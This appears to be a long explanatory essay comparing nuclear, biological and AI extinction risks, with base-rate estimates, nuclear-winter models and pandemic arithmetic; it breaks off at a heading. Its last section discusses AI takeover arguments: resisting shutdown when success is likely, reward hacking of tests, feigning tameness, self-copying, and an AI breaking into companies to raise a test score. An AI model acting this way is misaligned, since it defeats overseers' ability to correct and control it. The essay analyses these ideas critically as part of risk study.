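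These events alarmed people who followed terrorism. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several senior public figures and political scientists, most notoriously Graham Allison, predicted a mass-casualty attack within five or ten years. No such attack came. One explanation is that very few people want to kill on that scale, and another is that those who do cannot manage it.

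Whether lack of skill or lack of motive has done more to prevent attacks matters a good deal for AI, because a system that gives practical help can make up for missing skill but does much less to create motive. Aum had motive without enough skill, whereas the Soviet programme had plenty of skill and a government with strong reasons not to use the weapons. Two private efforts are too few to show which shortage usually protects the public more, but even one group like Aum is a reason not to rely on lack of motive alone. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord agrees that hardly anyone wants to use catastrophic biological weapons, but argues that as more people become able to make them, the chance that one of those people wants to use them still grows.

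Laboratory accidents can cause outbreaks without anyone intending harm. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The influenza strain that spread worldwide in 1977 resembled strains from the 1950s so closely that many virologists suspect it came from a stored sample, perhaps through a vaccine trial. The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed. Ord considers a laboratory escape very plausible and describes credible investigations as about evenly split. If they conclude that the virus came from a laboratory, the deadliest pandemic in a century will count as human-caused rather than natural.

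In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) estimated the chance that research on potentially pandemic pathogens would cause a global pandemic. They started from an earlier assessment, which put the yearly chance of this happening through an accident in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1%. They doubled this because the same assessment rated deliberate misuse about as serious a risk as accidents, then multiplied by four on the assumption that a quarter of such research is American. The result is 0.016% to 0.8% a year, or 1.6% to 55% over a century. That range is too wide to be much use for ranking risks, and it covers pandemics of any severity, not only those that would kill everyone.

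### Nuclear near misses

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, but some have come close. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, and for thirteen days the two governments tried to resolve the crisis while their forces prepared to fight. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues recount that President Kennedy thought the chance of nuclear war was between a third and a half.

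Other close calls began with faulty information. In May 1967 a solar storm disrupted American early-warning radars, and US forces suspected that the Soviet Union was jamming them before an attack. Military solar forecasters identified the cause in time. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. The system's satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for launches.

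It is hard to know whether such episodes show that war was likely and the world was lucky, or that several layers of checks stood between each error and a launch, and one of them held. Petrov could not have launched anything himself. Kennedy was at the center of the crisis and had better information than almost anyone, but he had no way to test his estimate.

### An annual rate for nuclear war

A simple estimate ignores the near misses and counts only years. From 1945 to 2026 there have been 81 years without nuclear use in war. It would be rash to infer that the risk is zero, so statisticians use rules that leave room for an event that has not happened yet. If something has happened *s* times in *n* years, Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance for the next year as

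(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

With no uses in 81 years, that is 1/83, or about 1.2%. The Jeffreys rule adds half an event instead of a whole one:

(*s* + ½) / (*n* + 1)

This gives 0.5/82, or about 0.6%. The rules start from different assumptions about the yearly risk. Laplace's treats every value from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, while the Jeffreys rule gives more weight to values near either end. The starting assumption makes a large difference when an event has never occurred in the period counted.

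| Rule | Next year | Next century, with a fixed yearly rate | Next century, updating after each peaceful year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1.2% | 70% | 55% |
| Jeffreys | 0.6% | 46% | 33% |

The middle column uses the usual conversion from a yearly to a century risk. The last column also accounts for each further year of peace, which would be evidence of a lower rate. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of a century without nuclear use is 82/83 × 83/84 × … × 181/182, which cancels to 82/182, or 45%, so the chance of at least one nuclear use is 55%.

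The four estimates for a century range from 33% to 70%, and all are based on the same 81 years. Including 1945, when nuclear weapons were used, would raise them. They also treat every year as equally risky, but Ord judges that Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought nuclear powers substantially closer to war, though not as close as in 1962.

These are chances of nuclear use in war, which could mean one small weapon on a battlefield. We can't measure from history what share of such wars would kill everybody. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumed 0.1% for illustration. Using Kennedy's lower figure of one in three, they put the extinction risk in 1962 at more than four times their most cautious ceiling for natural risks.

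A crisis year is an unfair comparison, though. Multiplying Laplace's 1/83 by the same 0.1% gives an extinction risk of 1 in 83,000 a year. That is about ten times the ceiling on natural extinction risk based on the genus, but almost equal to the 1 in 87,000 based on *Homo sapiens* alone. If only one nuclear war in 100,000 would end the species, the risk falls below both ceilings. History gives good reason to fear nuclear war more than an asteroid, but whether it is the greater extinction risk depends on how likely a nuclear war is to end the species, which has to be estimated with models.

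### Survivorship bias

Anyone who studies the human past will find that humanity survived, however dangerous that past was, because an extinction would leave nobody to study it. People could therefore believe that our species is safe when it has only been lucky.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort their bound. They assumed that early humans had to pass some further step, such as language or writing, before they could study their own past. In an extreme version, this step always takes almost 200,000 years. Everyone able to study the past would then see nearly 200,000 years of survival behind them, whatever the risk of extinction had been, so the record would be worthless as evidence of that risk.

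The problem mostly disappears if the time a species takes to produce scientists can vary. Suppose extinction typically came after 1,000 years. Most species would die out before producing scientists, and the few that did produce them would have developed unusually fast. Their scientists would look back on about 1,000 years of history, not 200,000. A long past is therefore still evidence of a low risk. In the simplest version of this model, the bias raises the strictest bound by a factor of only about 1.2, and the looser bounds by a factor of less than two. Timing does seem to have varied. Some groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

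For nuclear war, the bias depends on how many people would survive. A limited nuclear war would leave billions of survivors, so 81 years without one is fairly reliable evidence about how often such wars start. But nobody would be alive to observe the aftermath of a nuclear war that killed everybody, so the absence of one since 1945 is very weak evidence about how many nuclear wars would end that way.

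### Technologies with no record

Past survival is evidence of future safety only if the danger stays much the same. Before 1945, no single bomb had destroyed a city, so the record of earlier wars was no help in predicting the atomic bombings that year. For the same reason, humanity's survival so far is limited evidence about the risks from engineered pathogens and AI.

The rules for nuclear war don't give reliable estimates for AI. ChatGPT brought the technology to the general public in November 2022, and no AI catastrophe has happened in the four years since. From that record, Laplace's rule gives a 1/6 chance of one in the next year, about 17%, and the Jeffreys rule gives 10%. With only four years of data, these results mostly reflect the rules' starting assumptions. The rules also treat each year as a repetition of the same trial, which fits AI poorly because the systems of 2026 can do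 far more than those of 2022.

The lack of a catastrophe so far is evidence against a view only to the extent that people who hold it expected one by now. It counts against anyone who thought the chatbots of 2023 would bring down civilisation, but very little against people who fear systems that can outplan humans, because they also didn't expect a catastrophe on that scale before such systems existed.

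The method looks better suited to misuse, since malicious people and capable AI are both already here, but serious private attempts at biological attack were too rare before AI for a few years without one to tell us much. Two are known since about 1990, or one every 18 years. At that rate, the chance of seeing none in any four-year period is about 80%. If AI had doubled the rate, the chance would still be about 64%. Because four years without an attempt can't show whether AI has doubled the danger or had no effect, finding out requires measuring what the systems can do.

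## Models of how many people a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would kill

Nobody has fought a war with thousands of nuclear weapons or released a pathogen built to kill most of humanity, so researchers estimate the deaths with models. The nuclear models trace the physical steps from explosions to failed harvests, and researchers can compare some of these steps with volcanic eruptions, forest fires and ordinary farming. Models of an extinction-level pandemic are little more than arithmetic, because no pathogen that could cause one is known. Both kinds of model estimate how many people would die if a war or release happened, but not how likely either is.

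### From warheads to soot

A nuclear weapon that explodes over a city can start fires kilometres away. Where enough fuel burns at once, the fires may merge into a firestorm, whose rising hot air carries smoke high into the atmosphere. The smoke contains soot, or black carbon, which absorbs sunlight. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, can stay for years and spread around the world.

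Sunlight can lift the soot further by heating the dark particles, which warm the air around them and make it rise. The 2007 paper *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* simulated a war with 100 Hiroshima-size bombs on subtropical cities and found that this effect would carry the soot into the high stratosphere. The weapons had less than 0.03% of the explosive power of the world's arsenal, but the simulated climate was colder and drier for years.

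Reisner and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, modelled the same war but got a very different result, with no nuclear winter in any of their simulations. They work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. In their scenario, India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton weapons (a kiloton is the force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT). They simulated the fireballs and firestorms as well as the climate. The fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the 5 million tonnes that earlier studies had used, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where weather soon removes it.

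The team also ran its climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot placed between about 9 and 13 kilometres up, and the cooling then resembled that in the earlier studies. The two groups therefore largely agree about what soot would do at that height, but disagree about how much would get there. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), a comparison of the two groups' work, attributes the disagreement to how they treat the source of the soot and what kind of fire they expect. Robock and others argued in a published comment that the Los Alamos team had simulated a place with too little to burn, and the team defended its result in a reply.

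*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020) found that soot from such a war would block sunlight for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations. According to ZME Science, fires in dense city centres would cool the world by 1 to 1.5°C in this model, while fires in suburbs would have almost no effect. Much of the predicted cooling therefore depends on which parts of a city burn and how much wood, plastic and fuel they contain per hectare.

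Real fires have not settled whether smoke from burning cities would strongly cool the climate. Smoke from large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 reached the stratosphere, where sunlight lifted it higher and it lasted for months. This supports the lofting effect. Reisner's team also cites large forest fires as evidence against strong cooling. Those fires put at most 20,000 tonnes of soot into the air, a small fraction of what either side expects from burning cities. American air raids burned 69 Japanese cities in 1945, but the records of smoke and temperature from that year are too poor to show whether the climate responded.

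The US Congress requested *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review by the National Academies. The review did no modelling of its own and did not estimate deaths. It found that uncertainty accumulates at every step of the analysis, and that the first and last steps are especially uncertain: fires and their emissions, and the reactions of people and economies. Nobody knows how well rubble burns compared with standing buildings, or how much soot rain would remove as the smoke rises. The review recommended a series of projects in which several teams run their models on the same inputs, as climate scientists already do for global warming.

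Brian Toon, who helped develop the theory of nuclear winter, lectured on it at Stanford University in October 2026. The abstract, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), notes that nobody has measured the smoke from burning buildings and that no US agency has started a research programme. A United Nations scientific panel is updating the assessment of what a nuclear war would do, according to Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026).

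### From soot to famine

The most widely cited estimate of deaths comes from a team that included Robock and Toon and was led by Lili Xia of Rutgers University. In 2022 the team used a climate model to calculate how six different amounts of soot in the stratosphere would change temperature, rain and sunlight. It then used crop and fishery models to estimate the resulting harvests and catches, and calculated how many people each country could feed from its own production in the second year after the war.

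| Soot in the stratosphere | Weapons used on cities | Direct deaths | People without food at the end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 37 million tonnes | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 million tonnes | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

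The first three rows describe wars between India and Pakistan and are the basis for the team's finding that more than 2 billion people could die after such a war. The figure of more than 5 billion comes from the last row, which describes a war in which the United States and its allies fight Russia. In that war, famine threatens about fifteen times as many people as the explosions kill. Cropland cools by as much as 14.8°C, and the harvest, measured in calories, falls by about 90% in the third and fourth years. Even the smallest war cuts the harvest by 7%, a bigger drop than any since records began in 1961.

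Other models of a full-scale war give similar physical effects. Eos reported one in which average temperatures fell by nearly 10°C after two or three years and about 75% less sunlight reached the ground. In a crop model from Penn State, described by Firstpost, the world lost up to 80% of its maize. Reisner, who was not involved in the study Eos covered, told the magazine that the effect on climate was still unresolved.

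#### What the estimates assume

Xia's team starts with the soot already in the stratosphere, so it doesn't test whether the soot would get there, which is in doubt. The number of weapons is also high. The team assumes that 4,400 warheads strike cities, more than the 4,012 that SIPRI counts as deployed worldwide. The largest scenario that a National Academies committee recommends for future studies has 2,000 warheads, some of them aimed at targets outside cities. The committee also thinks a country at war would be more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it.

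A smaller war can produce more soot per weapon. In the table, 500 weapons on Indian and Pakistani cities produce nearly a third as much soot as 4,400 weapons on the cities of larger powers. South Asian cities are crowded, and in a bigger war many of the later weapons would hit places with less left to burn. India and Pakistan together had only about 350 warheads in 2025, most probably smaller than 100 kilotons, so they couldn't fight the two larger South Asian wars in the table today.

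Trade makes an even bigger difference to the South Asian estimates. The team assumes that every country stops exporting food. If people instead shared food evenly around the world, ate all the grain now fed to livestock and wasted nothing at home, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. More than 2 billion deaths would then result from hoarding and poor distribution, even though the world could still feed itself. Sharing on that scale is hard to imagine after a nuclear war, given that hundreds of millions of people were undernourished in 2020 despite more than enough food. With 150 million tonnes of soot, even these measures wouldn't feed everyone.

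The model also assumes that people eat all stored food in the first year, though rationing could make it last longer. Farmers in the model don't switch to hardier crops or build greenhouses, and nobody turns to seaweed or to foods that grow without sunlight. These assumptions all raise the estimated death toll. Other simplifications lower it. The model leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, frost damage and radioactive contamination, and it stops counting deaths at the end of the second year, before the harvest reaches its lowest point. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could bring down water and power systems far from any explosion, because modern supply networks sacrifice resilience for efficiency.

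#### Modelling in 2026

In April 2026 the University of Exeter announced results from a different climate model in *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption*. The study, *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe*, simulated the release of five million tonnes of soot directly into the stratosphere. The Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 1°C in the first year, with drops of around 5°C in Russia and 4°C in the United States, and the effects lasted about six years. The simulation confirms that a regional war could disrupt distant farms if the soot reaches the stratosphere. It does not test the Los Alamos result, because it placed the soot there from the start.

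It also tracked radioactive material attached to the soot and found that around 40% would fall in the Southern Hemisphere, which people often imagine as a refuge. The National Academies' review excluded radioactive fallout. Toon expects explosions in populated areas to kill ten times as many people as fallout.

Nuclear war could also cause long-term harm by damaging the ozone layer, which would let more ultraviolet light reach the ground. Le Page (2026), in *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*, reported a model in which a small war in the tropics damaged the ozone layer as much as a larger one between the United States and Russia. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimated that 5 million tonnes of soot would cause up to 75,000 extra deaths from skin cancer over a century. That is very few compared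 with 255 million people without food. The effect of the extra ultraviolet light on crops could matter more, but nobody has yet quantified it.

### Why a nuclear winter would leave survivors

In the worst case in the Rutgers study, taken at face value, 5.3 billion of the 6.7 billion people who lived in the studied countries in 2010 would have no food. About 1.4 billion could still eat, before subtracting those killed by the explosions. In most countries, fewer than a quarter of the people would survive to the end of the second year. Australia could feed its own population, because it grows a lot of wheat and the cooling there would do the crop little harm. New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries. Both would probably have to deal with large numbers of refugees.

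A death toll of 80% is far from extinction. A nuclear winter would end the species only if it also starved people in the least affected countries, including those who fish, herd animals or guard stored grain. As people died, the remaining food would last the survivors longer. The sea would keep producing some food, because plankton would decline less than crops. Ord concludes that there is no known scientific pathway from an all-out nuclear war with present arsenals to human extinction.

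Toon is more pessimistic and suggests that environmental damage and social breakdown together could cause ten times as many deaths as the explosions, "approaching the population of the planet". He compares the effects of the smoke to the aftermath of the asteroid that struck 66 million years ago and wiped out about 75% of known species, though he describes the asteroid's effects as more extreme. The comparison is a reason to be cautious about predictions for climates that models haven't been tested against. It doesn't show how a nuclear war would lead to human extinction, because none of those species could store food or plan for the following winter.

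Ord's conclusion is also limited to the weapons that exist, and he expects arsenals to grow, perhaps by a lot.

### How many people a pandemic would miss

A disease kills directly only the people it infects. Let *N* be the world's population, *a* the share of people who catch the disease and *f* the share of those infected who die. Then

survivors = *N*[(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *f*)]

The first term in the bracket covers people who never catch the disease, and the second covers those who catch it and recover. If a pandemic far worse than any in history infected 95% of a world population of 8.2 billion and killed 99% of those infected, about 488 million people would survive. About 410 million of them would never have been infected, and 78 million would have recovered.

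Making this disease more lethal would add few deaths, because the 410 million people it never infected would survive even if it killed everyone it did infect. Only 82 million would survive if it infected everybody at its current lethality. The formula simplifies to *N*(1 − *af*), so the share of people infected and the share of infected people killed count equally. Reach matters more here because the 95% infected is further from 100% than the 99% killed.

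| Share infected | Share of infected who die | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 488 million |
| 95% | 100% | 410 million |
| 100% | 99% | 82 million |
| 100% | 90% | 820 million |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 16 million |
| 99.9999% | 99.9999% | 16,400 |

In the last row, only one person in a million escapes infection and only one infected person in a million recovers. That still leaves more than three times the 5,000 survivors that the 2022 forecasting tournament used as its threshold for extinction. The table includes a row for 90% fatality because the deadliest known diseases that spread readily between people kill about nine in ten of those infected.

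In practice reach is also hard to increase. People live on remote islands, at polar stations and in communities that avoid outsiders, and others would cut themselves off once they heard what was happening. New Zealand largely kept COVID-19 out for well over a year, even though the disease killed only a small fraction of those it infected. A deadlier disease would give people a stronger reason to stay away from one another. The sick also have less time to infect others if they die quickly, so *a* and *f* are not independent, although the formula treats them as if they were.

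The formula leaves out people who die without catching the disease, from hunger, violence or the lack of ordinary medical care, and there could be very many of them. If nine in ten of the 488 million survivors later died that way, about 49 million people would be left. For fewer than 5,000 to be left, all but about one in 98,000 of the survivors would have to die. A disease has no way to target the people it missed, but RAND, an American research organisation, has studied whether an AI could use such weapons to kill everyone.

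#### Wildfire and stealth pandemics

In 2023, Anjali Gopal, Kevin Esvelt and two colleagues described two ways a pandemic might bring down civilisation. In one, the "wildfire" scenario, one or more diseases spread so fast and kill so many that essential workers fall ill or refuse to come in. Food, water and power supplies then fail, as does law enforcement. Many of the victims would never have been infected. The danger depends on how long a few critical services can keep running, so protective equipment for their workers could save a very large number of other people.

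A "stealth" pandemic, by contrast, would cause no symptoms at first, and most of humanity would catch it before doctors noticed. Quarantine would then come too late. This is the more worrying scenario for extinction because it would infect a larger share of people, but it would still miss communities with little outside contact. Gopal and colleagues think both scenarios would most likely begin with the accidental or deliberate release of an engineered pathogen.

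Defending against a stealthy pathogen means detecting it before anyone falls ill. Ord is hopeful about metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as one taken from waste water. An unfamiliar sequence that kept doubling would be a warning. He also favours better air filtering and germicidal ultraviolet light, which would slow many airborne diseases, including ones nobody has identified. These measures need little cooperation from the public, and unlike most biological research, they don't help an attacker. COVID-19 showed that scientists can develop vaccines within a year, but Ord found British and American spending on defence against future pandemics disappointing, even after the disease had killed millions.

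#### Mirror bacteria

Mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, would not fit the formula as well. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had been working towards mirror cells, called for a halt to work aimed at creating mirror bacteria. They argued that such bacteria would probably escape the immune systems of humans, animals and plants, and that few natural predators could eat them. If they are right, the bacteria could spread through soil and water and infect people who had no contact with anyone else, so isolation would protect people much less than it does from an ordinary contagious disease. Crops could die as well.

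Nobody can test this without making mirror bacteria, which is what the scientists want to prevent. Sceptics ask whether the bacteria would find enough to eat in a world of ordinary molecules. The 38 scientists considered this and thought some could. They also judged that making one was probably at least a decade away and would take a large, expensive effort. This is the main reason for optimism, because it leaves time to agree on limits. Researchers met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September to discuss those limits. They are difficult to set for mirror-image molecules, which are harmless by themselves and could make long-lasting medicines, but may also be steps towards a living mirror cell.

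### Estimates of extinction from biology

In their 2017 article, Millett and Snyder-Beattie also used three methods to estimate the risk of human extinction from biological threats. The simplest relied on a survey from a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, in which the median estimate was a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100.

For the second method, they used their estimate that research has a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of causing a pandemic each year, and assumed that one in 10,000 such pandemics would lead to extinction.

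The third method used a power law, a pattern in which each tenfold increase in size makes an event rarer by the same factor. Earlier research had found that deaths from chemical and biological terrorism roughly followed one, with attacks that killed ten times as many people about a third as common. If the pattern held all the way up, the share of attacks that killed more than 5 billion people would be

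(5,000,000,000)^(−0.5) ≈ 0.000014

One estimate of extinction risk is based on the assumptions that there is one attack a year and that a tenth of the enormous attacks would lead to extinction, which gives a risk of 1.4 in a million per year. A similar calculation for wars, whose death tolls also follow a power law, gave 0.5 in a million.

| Method | Chance of extinction per year | Over a century |
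|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | about 1 in 5,000 | about 1 in 50 |
| Pandemics from research | 1 in 63 million to 1 in 1.3 million | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 |
| Terrorism, by power law | 1 in 700,000 | 1 in 7,000 |
| War, by power law | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 20,000 |

The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of more than 10,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie didn't claim the figures were precise. They argued that even an extremely low chance of extinction could justify spending on prevention, because so many future lives would be lost.

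David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has criticised such estimates in a series of essays called *Exaggerating the Risks*. He objects that the survey reports the opinions of people at one conference without their reasons, and that people who attend a conference on catastrophes may be more worried than most. No evidence supports the figure of one pandemic in 10,000. The power law extrapolates from attacks that killed a handful of people, or at worst thousands, to attacks that would kill billions, and nobody has data on attacks that large.

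The last objection is the strongest. Past attackers mostly used agents that don't spread from person to person, so a curve fitted to their attacks contains no information about contagious weapons. The resulting estimate could as easily be too low as too high. Even so, the gap is large. Ord's own estimate for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 over the next century, is more than 200 times the highest calculated figure, and only the survey's estimate comes close to it.

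Thorstad also stresses how many obstacles lie between a dangerous pathogen and the death of everyone. Someone has to want that outcome, the weapon has to work the first time, in every climate and against people of every age, and doctors and governments all have to fail. Other critics of Ord add that as biotechnology spreads, more people use it to detect and cure disease. That is true, but having more defenders does not show that defence will succeed, because defenders have to protect everyone and an attacker can choose when to begin.

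The dispute is hard to resolve because biosecurity researchers often withhold the details of the scenarios that worry them most, for fear that someone will act on them. This caution is sensible, but it means outsiders can't see the reasons for a high estimate, so sceptics are entitled to give it less weight.

### Recovery after a collapse

Billions of deaths could be an existential catastrophe even without extinction, if civilisation never recovered. The number of survivors alone gives no reason to expect that. The 488 million survivors of the pandemic in the example are about as many people as lived in 1500, and the 1.4 billion who could still eat after the worst nuclear winter are more than lived in 1800. If the population grew by 1% a year, 488 million people would become 8.2 billion again in about 280 years. At 0.1% a year it would take about 2,800 years, which is still short compared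 with the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed.

In 2020, Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher on global catastrophes, considered whether humanity would survive disasters that killed 50%, 90% or 99.99% of people, the last of which would leave about 800,000 survivors. She thought it unlikely that any of them would lead directly to extinction. Survivors would have warehouses, tools, seeds and libraries, which would give them time to relearn how to farm. They would also live in small groups scattered across the world under different local conditions, and humanity would die out only if every group failed.

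One argument that a collapse could be permanent is that survivors would lack easily mined coal. Industry grew in the nineteenth century on coal that miners could reach with simple equipment, and people have since burned much of it. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks recovery is likely, but in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) he argues for leaving the remaining accessible coal in the ground in case survivors need it. Survivors would also be more vulnerable to another disaster, such as a new disease or a war fought with leftover weapons. Even if civilisation recovered, it might become a lasting tyranny.

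The Black Death and the epidemics in the Americas are only partial comparisons, because neither made every region of the world collapse at once. In the Americas, outsiders also did much of the rebuilding and decided what form it took. Ord has found no solid account of how a nuclear war with today's arsenals could permanently end civilisation, but nobody has a tested account of how a worldwide recovery would go.

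This uncertainty can matter more than the risk of extinction itself. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten large nuclear wars caused a worldwide collapse, and that one in ten of those collapses was permanent. Then 1% of large wars would be existential catastrophes, ten times the 0.1% that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumed, also for illustration, would cause extinction. If only one collapse in 1,000 was permanent, 0.01% of large wars would lead to permanent collapse.

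## Arguments and scenario studies about extinction by autonomous AI

Nobody can model an AI takeover the way physicists model a nuclear winter, so the case for fearing one rests mostly on reasoning. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a sceptical talk, describes physicists' worry in 1945 that the first atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. They calculated that it wouldn't, and could trust the answer because the laws of nuclear reactions were fairly well understood. No such laws describe how a machine more capable than its makers would behave, so people have to judge the argument step by step.

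### The argument in five premises

Writers set the argument out in different ways, but most versions depend on five claims:

1. People build AI systems that are very capable and pursue goals over long periods.
2. Some of these systems have goals their makers did not intend.
3. Most goals give a system reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off.
4. Such systems could defeat the people who try to stop them.
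5. The result is permanent.

Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, uses a similar chain of premises to conclude that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Ranking the three dangers requires a much weaker conclusion, because AI could be the largest of them even if the whole chain had only a modest chance of being true.

#### Capable systems and unintended goals

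The claim that people will build very capable systems has the most evidence behind it. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* argued in 2025 that language models no longer showed the rapid improvement of 2022 and 2023, but progress since then has made that objection outdated. Companies also have a reason to make systems that pursue goals, because customers will pay for an agent that finishes a long task without supervision.

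The psychologist Steven Pinker has a more lasting objection. He argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be increased without limit, that any system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that systems can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that this is enough for the argument. He points out that successive models have improved at translation, poetry and political forecasting together, often without special training in each. An internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Alexander sees no good reason to expect progress to stop just short of human ability.

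Alexander makes the stronger case in his exchange with Pinker about whether AI will keep improving, but Pinker's point about experiments still matters for how fast AI could make progress. A system can't work out how a new drug behaves in the body by reasoning alone, so it might not progress much faster than people do in fields that depend on slow physical tests.

Modern AI systems could develop unintended goals because developers train them by rewarding good results rather than by writing goals into them. Several different goals can produce the same results in training. A system rewarded when its software passes a set of tests might learn to write good software, or it might learn to make the tests pass by any means. The two look identical until the system encounters a situation where they lead to different behaviour.

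A chess program reliably stops its opponent from winning without any human desire to win, which counters the common objection that machines don't want anything. A better objection is that systems trained on an enormous amount of human writing learn roughly what people mean, so their goals might be only slightly wrong, and a slightly wrong goal usually leads to slightly wrong behaviour. How reassuring this is depends on what the system does when its goals conflict with its makers' wishes. Researchers can study that in present systems, so the claim about unintended goals is the easiest of the five to test.

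#### Reasons to seek power

The third claim is instrumental convergence. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but each person has a reason to control every resource that might help, so they end up in conflict. The article also notes that a system whose goal is easily satisfied, or which cares only about the near future, has much less reason to take control of everything.

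Whether resistance makes sense also depends on its chance of success. Suppose a system expects people to switch it off with probability *s* before it reaches its goal. If it resists, it succeeds with probability *r*, and otherwise they switch it off. It reaches its goal with probability 1 − *s* if it complies and with probability *r* if it resists, so resisting pays only if

*r* > 1 − *s*

If a system faces a 10% chance of shutdown, resisting serves its goal only if resistance is more than 90% likely to work. A system with a 50% chance of success would do better to cooperate, but a later version with the same goal and a 99% chance would do better to resist. Good behaviour in weak systems is therefore poor evidence of how strong ones will behave. However, this calculation assumes that the system cares only about its goal, and developers try to train systems that also care about following instructions.

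In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry answers "nothing much". He and fellow philosopher Simon Friederich think that the evolution of AI resembles the breeding of domestic animals more than natural selection. Developers keep the systems that people find useful, so they have no reason to produce selfish ones. This is the strongest objection to the power-seeking claim, because it explains why a system might be very capable without caring about its own survival. Its weak point is that developers can select only for behaviour they can see, and an AI, unlike a dog, might be clever enough to act tame until it had gained power.

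#### Whether people would lose

The claim that AI systems could defeat human opposition has much less support. Supporters often point out that humans drove less intelligent species to extinction. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* replies that intelligence doesn't decide which species survives. Its example is the spread of plants in the Late Devonian, which changed the atmosphere and is thought to have contributed to a mass extinction that destroyed three-quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants. The example shows that something less intelligent can wipe out a species, but it gives no reason to think that something more intelligent couldn't. It also shows that something can cause extinctions without having goals.

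Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that a superintelligent system could copy itself to so many places that nobody could switch off every copy. According to The Spectator, they also suggest that the system could email a laboratory and pay it to make a plague that only the system could cure. Both scenarios assume that defenders notice too late and have no comparable AI of their own. Many systems with different goals might stop one another from taking over the world, but people could still lose control to the competing systems as a group.

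The fifth claim, permanence, matters only if people survive, because extinction is permanent by definition. Human dictators grow old and die, and their successors quarrel, whereas an AI could copy itself and preserve its goals for much longer. But computers wear out, and an AI that depended on people to run power stations and make chips would leave them some bargaining power. Permanence is the least tested of the five claims, because no government or technology has lasted long enough to show what permanent control would require.

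### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor challenge the inference that a capable AI would become powerful. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades because businesses and governments had to reorganise themselves before they could make much use of either. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work.

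Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a laboratory can build a highly capable AI system long before anyone lets it run a hospital or an army, because organisations adopt technology most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Each failure along the way also gives organisations a reason to add controls. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to limit what AI systems may do, monitor them and keep ways to override them, as people already do with other powerful machines. In their view, a system that misunderstood its goals badly enough to threaten everyone would probably fail in smaller ways before anyone trusted it with much. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative. They would rather make society more resilient than take drastic measures against superintelligence, because such measures might concentrate power and create risks of their own.

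Narayanan had raised doubts earlier, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), published the same day as the 22-word statement. They argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. This is a reason to worry more about misuse and concentrated power than about an AI acting on its own.

The normal-technology view is the most serious objection to the claim that AI would defeat human opposition, because it doesn't depend on AI remaining weak. The objection is strongest if people decide how much power AI systems get. But a system that takes access without permission doesn't have to wait for a company to adopt it, and the AI that broke into Modal Labs and other companies to improve a test score shows that this can happen on a small scale. Companies and armies may also hand over control under competitive pressure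 before they have good evidence that it is safe. Even so, breaking into a company is much easier than running an economy, and the slow spread of earlier technologies is a good reason to doubt that even a brilliant AI would become powerful within weeks.

#### Multiplying the steps

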